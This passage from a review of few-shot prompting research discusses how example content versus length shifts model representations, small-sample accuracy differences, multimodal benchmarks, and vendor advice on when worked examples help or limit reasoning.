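shift = 1 − cosine similarity to the zero-shot state
content shift = shift after examples − shift after random text

For Llama 3.3 70B, this gives a content shift of 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067, so random text produced 79% of the total shift. For Granite 8B, random text produced 14%. The total shift poorly predicted whether examples would help on the news task. Models with a larger content shift tended to benefit more from examples, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but this correlation is based on ten models and falls to 0.50 without Granite.

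This control shows that a large internal change need not come from the examples' content. But Ovcharov did not measure accuracy with the random text, so the results don't show whether length alone makes a model answer worse. He also acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in more than its content.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did worse on the news articles with examples, falling from 58.3% to 55.9%. This is very thin evidence of harm, because the drop amounts to five answers out of 204, well within what chance could produce. The model was also compressed to store each weight in 4 bits, which may have affected the result.

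Ovcharov then stopped the model's final position from attending to the examples, and accuracy rose to 59.3%. He takes this as proof that the examples were causing harm. But the gain is only seven correct answers, and the result is only two answers better than with no examples. With differences this small, the examples may not have lowered accuracy at all.

Small samples are a common problem in comparisons of few-shot prompts. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), a prompt with three examples covered only three of the six possible labels, which could easily hurt accuracy, but the test set was too small to tell whether six examples did better.

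### Models and advice from 2026

Instruction-tuned models that also read images show a similar pattern. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion weights on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and judging their positions. The instruction-tuned models did well without examples and gained little or got worse with them, even when the examples resembled the query. Adding written reasoning to the examples often lowered accuracy further. A model wrote this reasoning, and when its answer was wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation. An explanation written this way can contain a poor argument for the right answer, so the quality of the examples may be part of the problem.

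Examples can still help the most capable models a great deal when they contain information the models need. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning off or set to low, on a puzzle about a network of fruit names. The models had to work out how the names were connected and give the one two steps to the right. The instruction listed the permitted answers but didn't explain the rule. All three models improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 of them. DeepSeek's advice therefore shouldn't be extended to every prompt for a recent model, especially a prompt that doesn't state the task.

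OpenAI's advice is narrower than DeepSeek's. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's guide for its o-series reasoning models recommends against chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for or demonstrate step-by-step reasoning. This advice does not apply to examples that show only the desired answer format.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from November 2026, describes how one developer decides when to give base models worked examples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised accuracy, though the effect varied by model. On harder problems, the developers left the examples out because they can limit how long a model reasons. A model that stops early because the examples were short has understood the task but copied their length. Leaving examples out only works if the model can start reasoning without one to follow. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base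 did well without examples, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse.
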